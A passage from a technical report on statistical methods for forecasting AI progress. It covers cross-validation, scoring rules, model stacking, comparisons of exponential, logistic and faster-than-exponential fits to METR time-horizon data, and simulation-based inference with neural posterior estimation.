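| 90% | −0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | −∞ | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The log score is the logarithm of the forecast probability of what happened, and the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Both are proper, unlike absolute error, which a forecaster can improve by stating probabilities more extreme than they believe.

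For a continuous quantity such as a time horizon, the log score uses the probability density at the observed value. It is the usual choice for comparing models because it accounts for the whole predictive distribution, but one observation far in the tail can dominate the total. The continuous ranked probability score, which compares the cumulative distribution with the outcome, is less sensitive to outliers.

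### The leave-one-out score

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define the leave-one-out score as:

score = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

Here y₋ᵢ is all the data except observation i. Computing the score exactly requires refitting the model once per observation. For a set of models of protein data, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) estimated that this would take 125 days. The approximation it describes, PSIS-LOO, took less than a minute.

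PSIS-LOO reuses the draws from the full fit. To remove the influence of observation i, it gives each draw θ a weight of 1 / p(yᵢ | θ), so draws that explain the observation poorly count for more. A few draws can get very large weights and make the result unstable. The method therefore fits a generalised Pareto distribution, which describes long tails, to the largest weights and replaces them with smoothed values.

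According to Stan's *loo glossary*, the approximation is reliable if that distribution's shape parameter, k, is below the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the number of draws. The limit is 0.67 with 1,000 draws and 0.7 from about 2,200 draws upward. A higher k means that removing the observation changes the posterior too much for reweighting to work. The forecaster can then refit the model without that observation, or use K-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, ten parts and leaves out one at a time. Inspecting the observation can also help, since a very high k often comes from an outlier, a data error or a badly specified model.

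When two models' scores differ by less than 4, their predictions are about equally good by Stan's standard. The forecaster should compare a larger difference with its standard error. With fewer than 100 observations, the standard error is usually too small. Doubling it is a rough correction, which trends fitted to a few dozen AI systems nearly always need. Suppose one trend model beats another by 10 points with a standard error of 5. The normal approximation gives a 98% probability that the higher-scoring model predicts better. Doubling the standard error lowers this to 84%.

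### Leaving out groups

In cross-validation, which data to leave out depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, recommends leaving out single observations to test predictions within existing groups, and whole groups to test predictions for new groups.

In the hierarchical model of AI developers, the developer with a long series had a measured rate of 4.0 doublings a year, and the model estimated 3.7. Without any of that developer's data, the model would predict a measured rate of 2.8, the average across developers, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Only a test that leaves out all of a developer's data is relevant to forecasting a developer with no releases yet.

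PSIS-LOO usually fails here, because removing a whole group changes the posterior for that group's own parameters so much. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, found that averaging over those parameters first makes the approximation much more reliable:

p(yⱼ | shared parameters) = ∫ p(yⱼ | θⱼ, shared parameters) × p(θⱼ | shared parameters) dθⱼ

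In the developer example, this integral has an exact answer, a normal distribution with variance τ² + sⱼ². Most models need a numerical method. Of the methods Riha and colleagues tested, the Laplace approximation was often the fastest but could be biased, while bridge sampling was more accurate but slower. With only five or six developers, refitting the model once per developer is simpler.

### Leaving out the future

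The leave-one-out score is too optimistic about forecasts, because each prediction uses later observations as well as earlier ones. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, fit the model to the first L observations, score its prediction of the next M, add one observation and repeat:

score = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ₊₁, …, yᵢ₊ₘ | y₁, …, yᵢ), for i = L to N − M

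where N is the length of the series. To save time, they keep the draws from an earlier fit and reweight them by the probability of the observations added since then. They refit only when k exceeds 0.7.

One test of the approximation used 98 annual water levels of Lake Huron, starting with the first 20 years and predicting one year ahead. The exact score was −93.5, and the approximation gave −93.6 with only three refits for 78 predictions. The leave-one-out score was −88.9, which overstates how well the model predicts the following year.

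Ideally, M should match the length of the real forecast, but short records make this difficult. METR's series begins in 2019, so a forecaster who fitted a model to the first three years could test only two separate two-year forecasts. With so few tests, chance can easily decide which model scores best. For choosing between models, Vehtari therefore suggests that K-fold cross-validation may work better than leaving out the future, if it scores each held-out block of observations jointly. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) found that joint scores vary less and select the right model more often than scores for one observation at a time.

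### Interval coverage

Forecasters can also check whether their intervals contain the stated share of outcomes. A more complete test takes each observation in turn and uses the model fitted without it to compute the probability of a value at or below the one observed. If the model is well calibrated, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasters can interpret a histogram of them in the same way as a histogram of the ranks in simulation-based calibration.

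Tesso and Vehtari show that these probabilities are not independent, because any two of the fits share nearly all their data. Standard tests therefore reject uniformity too rarely, and they propose tests that account for the dependence.

Coverage is also hard to judge from a small sample. Out of 20 independent forecasts, even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would contain 16 or fewer of the outcomes 13% of the time. Good coverage also doesn't make a forecast informative, since someone who ignores all recent data can achieve it with very wide intervals. The log score helps distinguish informative forecasts from uninformative ones because it is higher for a narrow distribution around the outcome than for a wide one.

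### Combining models by stacking

If no model is clearly best, a forecaster can mix their predictive distributions. Stacking chooses the weights w that would have given the mixture the best leave-one-out score:

maximise Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ × p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, model k) ), with no negative weights and a total weight of 1

Suppose model A gives six held-out observations a density of 0.8 each and four others a density of 0.1 each, while model B gives the two groups densities of 0.2 and 0.7, respectively. The total log score is −10.5 for A and −11.1 for B. Stacking gives A a weight of 57%, and the mixture scores −7.8, much better than either model alone.

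The older method, Bayesian model averaging, weights each model by its posterior probability. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), Yao, Vehtari and colleagues object that with enough data this puts all the weight on one model, even if every candidate is wrong. Weights proportional to the exponential of the leave-one-out score behave similarly. With 100 observations in the same proportions as above, they would give model A 99.5% of the weight, while stacking would still give it 57%. Posterior probabilities also depend heavily on the width of the priors. Yao and colleagues note that making an already vague prior ten times wider can cut a model's probability about tenfold while hardly changing its predictions.

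Stacking weights are not probabilities that the models are true. If two models make the same predictions for every held-out observation, any split of the weight between them gets the same score, even if their forecasts for 2030 differ by years.

### Nguyen and Fithian's test of the time horizon

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian used held-out tests to examine an assumption behind METR's time horizons, that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They had results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and compared three models:

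- **The baseline** gives each system its own ability but uses the same slope for all of them: log odds of success = αⱼ − β × log₂(t). It had done best in a comparison of success curves in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).
- **The shared-curve model** replaces log₂(t) with f(log₂ t), where f is a smooth curve that can bend but never falls. All the systems share it.
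- **The item response model** also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, with some of the variation shared within families of similar tasks. It allows for correlation between repeated attempts.

The tasks belong to 79 families. Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the fifth. Dividing the tasks individually would have made the test too easy, because the fitted data could have included tasks from the same family as a held-out task.

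They used the log score, the Brier score and two scores that test the estimated time horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer one. The expected penalties for the two are equal at the task length where the true success rate is 80%, so the true horizon has the lowest expected penalty. The published version averages over nearby percentages to reduce noise. The four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, gave 12 measures, and both new models had better average scores than the baseline on every one.

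The improvement comes mainly from a nearly flat stretch in the curve between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Most of the gain was for systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the three models nearly agree. The results for most individual systems were too noisy to show a difference, so the case for the new models depends on the pooled scores.

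A tenfold increase in time horizon therefore doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 0.5 and f rises by 0.5 over the first range and by 3.3 over the second. A system's odds of success on any given task then have to grow 1.3-fold to cross the first range and 5.2-fold to cross the second.

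The finding does not overturn METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities αⱼ from the item response model, and the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's straight-line method uses each system's results on tasks of every length, so a local flat stretch has little effect on it. A forecaster can reasonably read METR's chart as a steady rise in ability, but should be more careful about interpreting the hours on its axis.

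Nguyen and Fithian assumed the human times were accurate. Errors in those times can also flatten a curve, but they would have to be unusually large for times between 2 and 30 minutes to produce this pattern.

Neither new model has a posterior, because Nguyen and Fithian fitted both by maximum likelihood (weighted, for the shared curve). Held-out scores require only predicted probabilities, so forecasters can use them to test any model that produces those, whatever software they fitted it with.

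### Forecasts beyond the data

Every test in this section scores a model's predictions of data already collected. Vehtari argues that a model that can't generalise within the range of its data won't generalise outside it either. Success within the range doesn't guarantee success outside it, though, as the four trend shapes in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* showed.

Forecasts of AI progress often go far outside the range of the data. Ho and colleagues extrapolated to a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. At 40 hours a week, 17 weeks is 680 hours, more than 20 times the length of any task in the suite METR used in early 2026. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those measured so far. If difficulty flattens again for a stretch beyond 30 hours,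 AI would reach a 17-week horizon sooner than a straight line implies, and if it rises steeply, later. Forecasters can't learn which to expect from held-out tests on the existing tasks.

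## Telling exponential, levelling-off and faster-than-exponential trends apart

The forecast date of a distant milestone depends heavily on whether the trend stays exponential, levels off or becomes faster than exponential before then. A forecaster can write each of these trends as a formula, fit all the formulas to the same data, and check whether one fits better than the others. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, so that a rise of 1 in y is one doubling, and let x be the number of years since the series began.

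| Shape | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bx | Constant, at 1/b years |
| Quadratic | y = a + bx + cx², with c > 0 | Keeps shrinking but never reaches zero |
| Power law | y = a + bxᵖ | Shrinks if p > 1, lengthens if p < 1 |
| Logistic | y = a + L × σ(k(x − m)) | Shrinks until year m, then lengthens without limit |
| Finite-date | y = a − c × log₂(1 − x/T) | Shrinks to zero at year T |

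If y follows a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. The 10% rule from the *AI 2027* forecast is the finite-date shape with c = 6.6. The hyperbolic curve that Epoch AI tested, y = a + b/(T − x), also becomes infinite at year T, but it rises more steeply than the finite-date shape just before then.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

The logistic shape in the table puts a ceiling on the logarithm of the horizon. A ceiling can also apply to the horizon H itself. If the ceiling is K and the early growth rate is r, logistic growth slows as follows:

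growth rate = r × (1 − H/K)

At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than exponential. Suppose that the ceiling is 1,000 hours and the early doubling time is METR's 131 days:

| Horizon | Growth rate compared with exponential | Doublings behind the exponential | Months since 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 99% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 100 hours | 90% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 250 hours | 75% | 0.42 | 22 |
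| 500 hours | 50% | 1.0 | 28 |

METR's interval for a single system often extends a full doubling in each direction, so a slowdown would be very hard to see until the horizon was a good fraction of its ceiling. METR rejects logistic trends partly because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust an estimated ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

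### Four shapes fitted to METR's data

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted the first four shapes to METR's results in Stan. This is the same refit that started the dispute over 80% horizons. Where METR estimates the horizons first and the trend afterwards, Moss estimated everything in one model:

success ~ Bernoulli(σ(discriminationⱼ × (abilityᵢ − difficultyⱼ)))

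difficultyⱼ ~ Normal(a₀ + a₁ × log tⱼ, s)

abilityᵢ ~ Normal(f(xᵢ), u)

Here i is an AI system, j is a task, and f is the trend shape, the only part that differs between the four models. The parameter u lets systems released on the same date differ in ability.

The data ran up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Under the linear shape, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The leave-one-out scores of the four shapes differed by at most about 6 points, but their forecasts for the 50% horizon differed by years:

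| Shape | One-month horizon: mean date | 95% interval | 125-year horizon: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Logistic | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

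The linear model's interval for the 125-year horizon is the narrowest of the three because the model leaves out uncertainty about curvature. A forecaster who reported only that model would therefore seem better informed than one who reported either of the others. Moss also warns that all the intervals are too narrow, since the models treat human completion times as exact.

The similar scores are weaker evidence of a tie than they seem, because when a single result is left out, the system's other results still determine its ability quite precisely, and the prediction hardly depends on f. Leaving out whole systems, or all the later ones, would test the trend more directly. Moss's fitted power law was faster than exponential, which is mild evidence against slowing growth.

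Kwa suggested in a comment that the curved shapes would fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019. Moss then refitted all the models to the longer record, and their scores were within about 3 points of one another. However, the older systems added a visible kink to the data that no single smooth curve fit well.

### Why the finite-date model learned nothing

Moss also tried a model in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior.

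Suppose, for example, that horizons double 5.6 times over two years of data. Two finite-date curves pass through the first and last points, one becoming infinite at year 6 and the other at year 12. Between those points, they differ by at most 0.16 doublings, or about 11% in the horizon. The likelihood is therefore nearly the same for both dates, and their relative posterior probabilities depend almost entirely on the prior. Only dates very soon after the last observation would bend the curve enough for the data to rule them out.

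Waiting makes the two curves easier to tell apart, but slowly at first. Six months after the last observation, they are 0.27 doublings apart, still well within the error for one system. After two years they are 2.7 doublings apart, and the faster-than-exponential curve is only two years from becoming infinite.

### The case for levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau was about as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon gains the most hours per year, fell on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate the slowdown had already begun.

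This result depends on how they measured error. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm. GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes, so an error of 10% adds 188 to the sum of squared errors. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, and predicting 8 minutes adds only 16. The last few systems therefore largely determine the fit, while the earlier years, which contain most of the evidence for exponential growth, have almost no effect on it.

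Their second model has a better rationale. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, each with its own logistic curve:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

A series of separate breakthroughs can look like a single exponential, because when one technology levels off, the next can keep their product growing. Ge and colleagues fitted this model in Stan and put the inflection points at November 2024 for base capability (capability without reasoning) and June 2026 for reasoning (what reasoning training adds). Growth would then continue only if another breakthrough of similar size followed, and they left others to judge how likely that was.

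The two-logistic model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't fair, because the models have different numbers of parameters and minimise different errors. Their own results support this caution, since their two-exponential model had an error of 2,875 even though it includes a single exponential as a special case. It did worse than METR's curve because they fitted it to success rates on tasks but scored it on horizons.

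Later measurements count against both forecasts. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. If the simple curve passes close to GPT-5, released two months after that point, its ceiling can't be much above 4.6 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6's interval starts at 5.3 hours. The two-logistic forecast departs from METR's exponential in about July 2026 and then flattens, but METR still found exponential growth in November. These measurements don't rule out a higher ceiling, for the reason given in the table above.

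Slower growth in computing power is a more testable reason for a slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a model in which the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power for research and training, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections implied slower growth in computing power from about 2028, which moved the projected date for a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033.

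Their model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments and not on research labour, so AI that does research can't speed up that progress. METR's finding that AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic makes this assumption doubtful. Still, the approach adds information that the horizons don't contain. A forecaster could include projected compute as a predictor in the trend model, so that data on chips and spending help estimate how much the trend bends.

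### One bend or continuing acceleration

A broken line is another way to describe faster growth. Moss wanted to fit one but decided against it because of the computing time. A data science undergraduate who read the post fitted one and found a breakpoint in early 2024, where the slope rose more than sevenfold, from 0.41 to 3.14. In a stacked mixture with the plain straight line, the broken line got 64% of the weight.

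That is a modest preference, not a 64% probability, and the undergraduate noted that the two models fit almost equally well. There is also little evidence about the earlier slope, since only five of the 15 systems in Ge and colleagues' list date from before 2024.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is unlikely to explain the bend in the trend. Steady gains in ability would carry a system through that stretch unusually fast, which could create a false bend, but Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability follow METR's horizons closely.

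In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight trend shapes by fitting them to earlier data and testing them on later data, mainly by their error over the following six months. Across METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a mathematics index, a pair of straight lines did best overall, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and was two to three times as steep.

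A single straight line best fitted a fourth measure, which was built from the WeirdML benchmark. WeirdML gives systems no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained systems for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems.

Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines on individual measures. The choice between them matters a great deal for a long forecast, because a pair of lines implies that growth sped up once and will now continue at a constant rate, while a quadratic or hyperbolic curve implies that it will keep speeding up. The finite-date example showed that six-month predictions barely help to tell them apart.

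### Hyperbolic growth relative to people

The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for a finite-date curve using a different measure. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so the post defines an AI system's horizon as the task length up to which it succeeds more often than METR's human testers. Suppose that the log odds of success are α − β × log₂ t for the AI system and αₕ − βₕ × log₂ t for people. The two curves cross where:

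log₂ t = (α − αₕ) / (β − βₕ)

As the AI system's slope β falls towards the human slope βₕ, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon goes to infinity. An infinite horizon means only that people no longer overtake the AI system on longer tasks, not that its capability is unlimited.

This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The post compared exponential and hyperbolic trends using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters:

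AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × log(maximum likelihood)

With a correction for small samples, the hyperbolic curve got 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon but only 45% for METR's ordinary horizon, so the result doesn't support a date when METR's ordinary horizon becomes infinite.

The post acknowledges that the 99% figure depends heavily on which systems are included. It leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were far off the later trend. A commenter objected that β had shown no consistent trend across systems, and the post itself calls the trend noisy.

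The measure also becomes unstable as the slopes converge. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, compared with 0.38 for people, which gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The previous record was 440 minutes. Doubling the gap between the slopes, with nothing else changed, would halve log₂ t and reduce the horizon to about 15 months.

The human results are another weakness, because METR doubts that its testers had enough incentive to finish long tasks. According to the fitted curve, they succeeded at about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed at 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 36 minutes, slightly below that of its predecessor in the record. The date at which AI would pass people at every length moves much less, from September to December 2026, but only because the model assumes a hyperbola. If that assumption is wrong, the date's stability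 isn't reassuring.

### Bayes factors and averaging over shapes

A Bayesian can also compare shapes by how probable each one made the observed data. For two models M₁ and M₂, the Bayes factor is:

BF = p(y | M₁) / p(y | M₂), where p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Multiplying the prior odds of the two models by the Bayes factor gives their posterior odds. Unlike AIC, the Bayes factor needs no separate penalty for complexity, because a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets and so assigns less to the one observed.

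The integral averages the likelihood over the prior, so the width of the prior affects the answer directly. Suppose that the data put the curvature c of a quadratic trend at 0.4, with a standard error of 0.2. The linear model sets c to zero, and the quadratic model gives it a normal prior centred on zero:

| Standard deviation of the prior for c | Posterior mean of c | Bayes factor for quadratic | Probability of quadratic, from even odds |
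|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 42% |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 7% |

A forecaster who chose the widest prior to be neutral would get strong evidence for a straight line. A prior predictive check would expose the problem, because with a standard deviation of 20 the growth rate would typically change by 40 doublings a year every year, which nobody believes. The two narrower priors are defensible, and under both of them the data provide little evidence either way. Moss let AI coding tools choose the priors and didn't test other choices, so Bayes factors computed from those models would need particular caution.

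Given a weight for each shape, the forecaster can average their forecasts:

p(date | y) = Σₖ p(date | y, shape k) × p(shape k | y)

Lognormal curves matched to Moss's intervals put the probability of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 at roughly 85% for the quadratic, 65% for the power law, less than 1% for the linear shape and almost zero for the logistic. With equal weights on all four, the average is 38%. With 70% on the linear shape and 10% on each of the others, it is 15%. If the data doubled the odds of the two accelerating shapes, the quadratic and the power law, relative to the other two, the equal-weights forecast would rise from 38% to 50%.

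The average is the right number for making a single decision, but it doesn't show where the forecasts differ. It also covers only the four shapes on the list, which leaves out, for example, a trend with a second bend.

### What the later data show

METR's original plot stopped in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, because the task suite had too few long tasks to measure stronger systems. The series resumed on 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published their update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update uses longer, more open-ended tasks and that growth remains exponential on tasks where software can check the answer. Results were weaker on tasks requiring judgement, such as designing evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the AI's designs useful. Forecasters can therefore use the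 series to test trend shapes for checkable technical work, but not yet for research as a whole.

The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported is just below Moss's interval. At that rate, a horizon of one work week in November 2026 would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in mid-2027. Even if a month is counted as 730 hours, the horizon would reach it by about the start of 2028. Both dates are earlier than Moss's linear interval, which begins in March 2028, but a slightly steeper straight line would explain the earlier dates as well as a curve would.

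It also suggests that an expected slowdown hasn't happened. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written when horizons were doubling every 3.5 months, included a scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026.

Errors in the recorded human completion times are unlikely to have produced the overall trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included uncertainty about those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. The analysis couldn't test for an error that grows with task length. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and recent growth would look slower than it was.

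The Epoch Capabilities Index also extends to late 2026. It can show whether growth has sped up, but not the shape of the trend, because its units are arbitrary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the twofold speed-up METR found at Anthropic is relative to the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's time horizons show a smaller speed-up of about 1.2 times, with the doubling time falling from 131 days to 3.6 months. The two figures cover different systems and tasks, so they needn't conflict, but a forecaster could get a nearly straight trend from the time horizons and a sharply accelerating one from the Anthropic figure.

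If the doubling at Anthropic is real, a single straight line doesn't describe that company's trend since 2024. A second bend, a quadratic and a finite-date curve would all still be possible. One measured speed-up can't show whether the acceleration will compound, as Cotra's extrapolation requires.

If growth is exponential, fitting has nonetheless narrowed the recent doubling time to a range whose upper end is about 1.4 times its lower end. The choice of trend shape still moves the forecast date for a 125-year horizon by more than two and a half years. The one-month horizon should provide an earlier test. Moss's linear model will have failed if AI reaches that horizon during 2027, and the quadratic model will have failed if AI hasn't reached it by November 2028. To run this test, METR will need enough month-long tasks with reliable human completion times.

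## Fitting simulators whose likelihood cannot be written down

Every model fitted so far has a formula for the probability of the data, which the sampler evaluates at each step. Many simulators have no usable formula. For example, an economic model may simulate thousands of firms and households that make partly random decisions and react to one another. A forecaster can run the model but can't calculate how probable a particular record of economic growth is under given inputs.

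Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, trace the difficulty to the hidden steps inside each run. If z stands for all of them, the likelihood is:

p(y | θ) = ∫ p(y, z | θ) dz

Suppose a simulator follows 100 companies for 24 months, and each company decides every month whether to use AI, influenced by what the others did. There are 2²⁴⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10⁷²². Many of them could lead to the same total number of users, and the program would have to add up all their probabilities to calculate the likelihood of that total.

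If the hidden steps are continuous and fixed in number, Stan or NumPyro can avoid this problem by treating them as extra unknowns. Cranmer and colleagues recommend using such internal structure wherever it exists. The methods in this section, called simulation-based inference, are for the remaining cases, because they only require that the simulator can be run.

### Approximate Bayesian computation

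The oldest widely used method is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). In its simplest form, the forecaster:

1. draws inputs from the prior
2. runs the simulator with them
3. reduces the output to a few summary statistics, such as average growth and its variability
4. keeps the inputs if the simulated summaries are within a chosen tolerance of the real ones

The inputs that remain are approximate draws from the posterior. The first example in this report did this by hand when it kept only the runs whose simulated slope was within 0.05 of the measured 2.8 doublings a year. Widening the tolerance in that example has the following effect:

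| Tolerance | Runs kept | Posterior mean of g | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 2.73 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 2.71 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 53% | 2.54 | 0.56 |

A loose tolerance wastes fewer runs, but it pulls the estimate towards the prior and nearly doubles its uncertainty.

The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of summaries. If three independent summaries each match in 1% of runs, only one run in a million matches all three. Collecting 1,000 draws would then take a billion runs, or more than three years on one processor at a tenth of a second per run. Loosening the tolerances until each summary matches in 10% of runs cuts this to 28 hours but makes the posterior less accurate.

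More efficient versions of ABC concentrate on inputs close to those that have already produced output similar to the data. Even so, Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models*, note that the methods economists had been using typically needed many hundreds of thousands of simulator runs. The choice of summaries also matters, because the fit cannot use any information they leave out.

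### Neural posterior estimation

ABC throws away nearly every run. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) instead uses all of them to train a neural network that takes data as input and returns a probability distribution for the simulator's inputs. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, give the quantity that training minimises:

loss = average of −log q(θ | y) over simulated pairs of θ and y

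Here q is the distribution the network returns, and the loss is the negative log score. Because the log score is proper, the network gets the best average score by returning the true posterior for each dataset. In the growth-rate example, a well-trained network would turn a measured slope s into a normal distribution with mean 0.17 + 0.92s and standard deviation 0.29. For a slope of 2.8, this gives the same answer as Bayes' rule.

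A normal distribution is often too simple to describe the posterior. Deistler and colleagues give the example of a ball thrown with fixed force at an unknown angle. A distance of 13 metres could come from a low or a high throw, but not from one in between, so the posterior for the angle has two peaks. Networks called normalising flows can represent such shapes by passing a simple distribution through a series of reversible transformations. Deistler and colleagues trained one on 1,000 simulated throws.

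Most of the successful applications have used at least a few thousand simulations. Once trained, the network returns a posterior for new data within milliseconds, whereas ABC has to compare its runs with the new data and may need more runs. This reuse of a trained network, called amortisation, is most useful to a forecaster fitting the same model to many countries or starting dates.

Two related methods train a network to stand in for the likelihood, and then use a sampler such as MCMC to obtain the posterior:

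- Neural likelihood estimation approximates p(y | θ) directly. It suits data made up of many independent observations, because the forecaster can multiply their likelihoods.
- Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell real pairs of inputs and outputs from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a pair an 80% chance of being real, the data are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as probable under those inputs as they are on average under the prior.

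With either method, the forecaster can change the prior without retraining as long as the simulations cover the new prior's range, whereas an NPE network has the prior built into it.

### Software

The two main general-purpose packages are sbi and BayesFlow, both for Python. According to *sbi reloaded* (2024), sbi runs on PyTorch, offers all three neural methods and needs only the inputs and outputs of a simulator, which can be written in any language. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete redesign of BayesFlow that runs on PyTorch, JAX or TensorFlow and also compares models, which sbi doesn't. *GenSBI* (2026) adds newer types of network for JAX users.

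In BayesFlow, the growth-rate example looks roughly like this:

```python
import numpy as np
import bayesflow as bf

def prior():
    return {"g": np.random.normal(2, 1)}

def measure(g):
    return {"slope": np.random.normal(g, 0.3)}

workflow = bf.BasicWorkflow(
    simulator=bf.make_simulator([prior, measure]),
    adapter=bf.Adapter()
        .convert_dtype("float64", "float32")
        .rename("g", "inference_variables")
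        .rename("slope", "inference_conditions"),
    inference_network=bf.networks.FlowMatching(),
)
workflow.fit_online(epochs=50, batch_size=64, num_batches_per_epoch=100)
draws = workflow.sample(conditions={"slope": np.array([[2.8]])}, num_samples=1000)
```

The program never evaluates a probability. It trains on 320,000 simulated pairs, far more than this problem needs. For a predator-prey model with four unknown inputs, Kühmichel and colleagues used 10,000 simulations and trained the network in minutes.

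### Posteriors that are too narrow

A network can train without any obvious problem and still return intervals that are too narrow. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested ABC and neural methods on seven problems, using 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. They measured expected coverage, which is how often the credible region contains the true inputs when the data come from the simulator.

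Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was most common with few simulations, but running many didn't reliably fix it. Methods that repeatedly focus new simulations on the most promising inputs tended to do worse than amortised ones. This may be because later rounds run few simulations at inputs that an early round wrongly ruled out.

Newer networks haven't eliminated the problem. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reports good calibration on most of its test problems but clear overconfidence on one, where the data included 92 irrelevant noisy values.

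Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer intervals that are too wide to ones that are too narrow, since wrongly excluding a true value can misdirect research. Both errors matter to a forecaster, though not equally. If the true posterior is normal, reporting half the correct standard deviation lowers the expected log score by 0.81, while reporting twice the correct value lowers it by 0.32.

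In one set of tests, averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, though coverage sometimes remained too low. Forecasters can also relabel a network's 97% regions as 90% regions if they contain the true inputs in 90% of simulated cases.

Amortisation makes these checks practical, as it does for simulation-based calibration, because the same network can analyse thousands of simulated datasets. Hermans and colleagues needed about 200 days of processor time to test an amortised method on the problems they used for every method, and 2,800 days to test one that had to start again with each dataset. However, even a network that always returned the prior would pass a coverage test.

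### When the simulator is wrong

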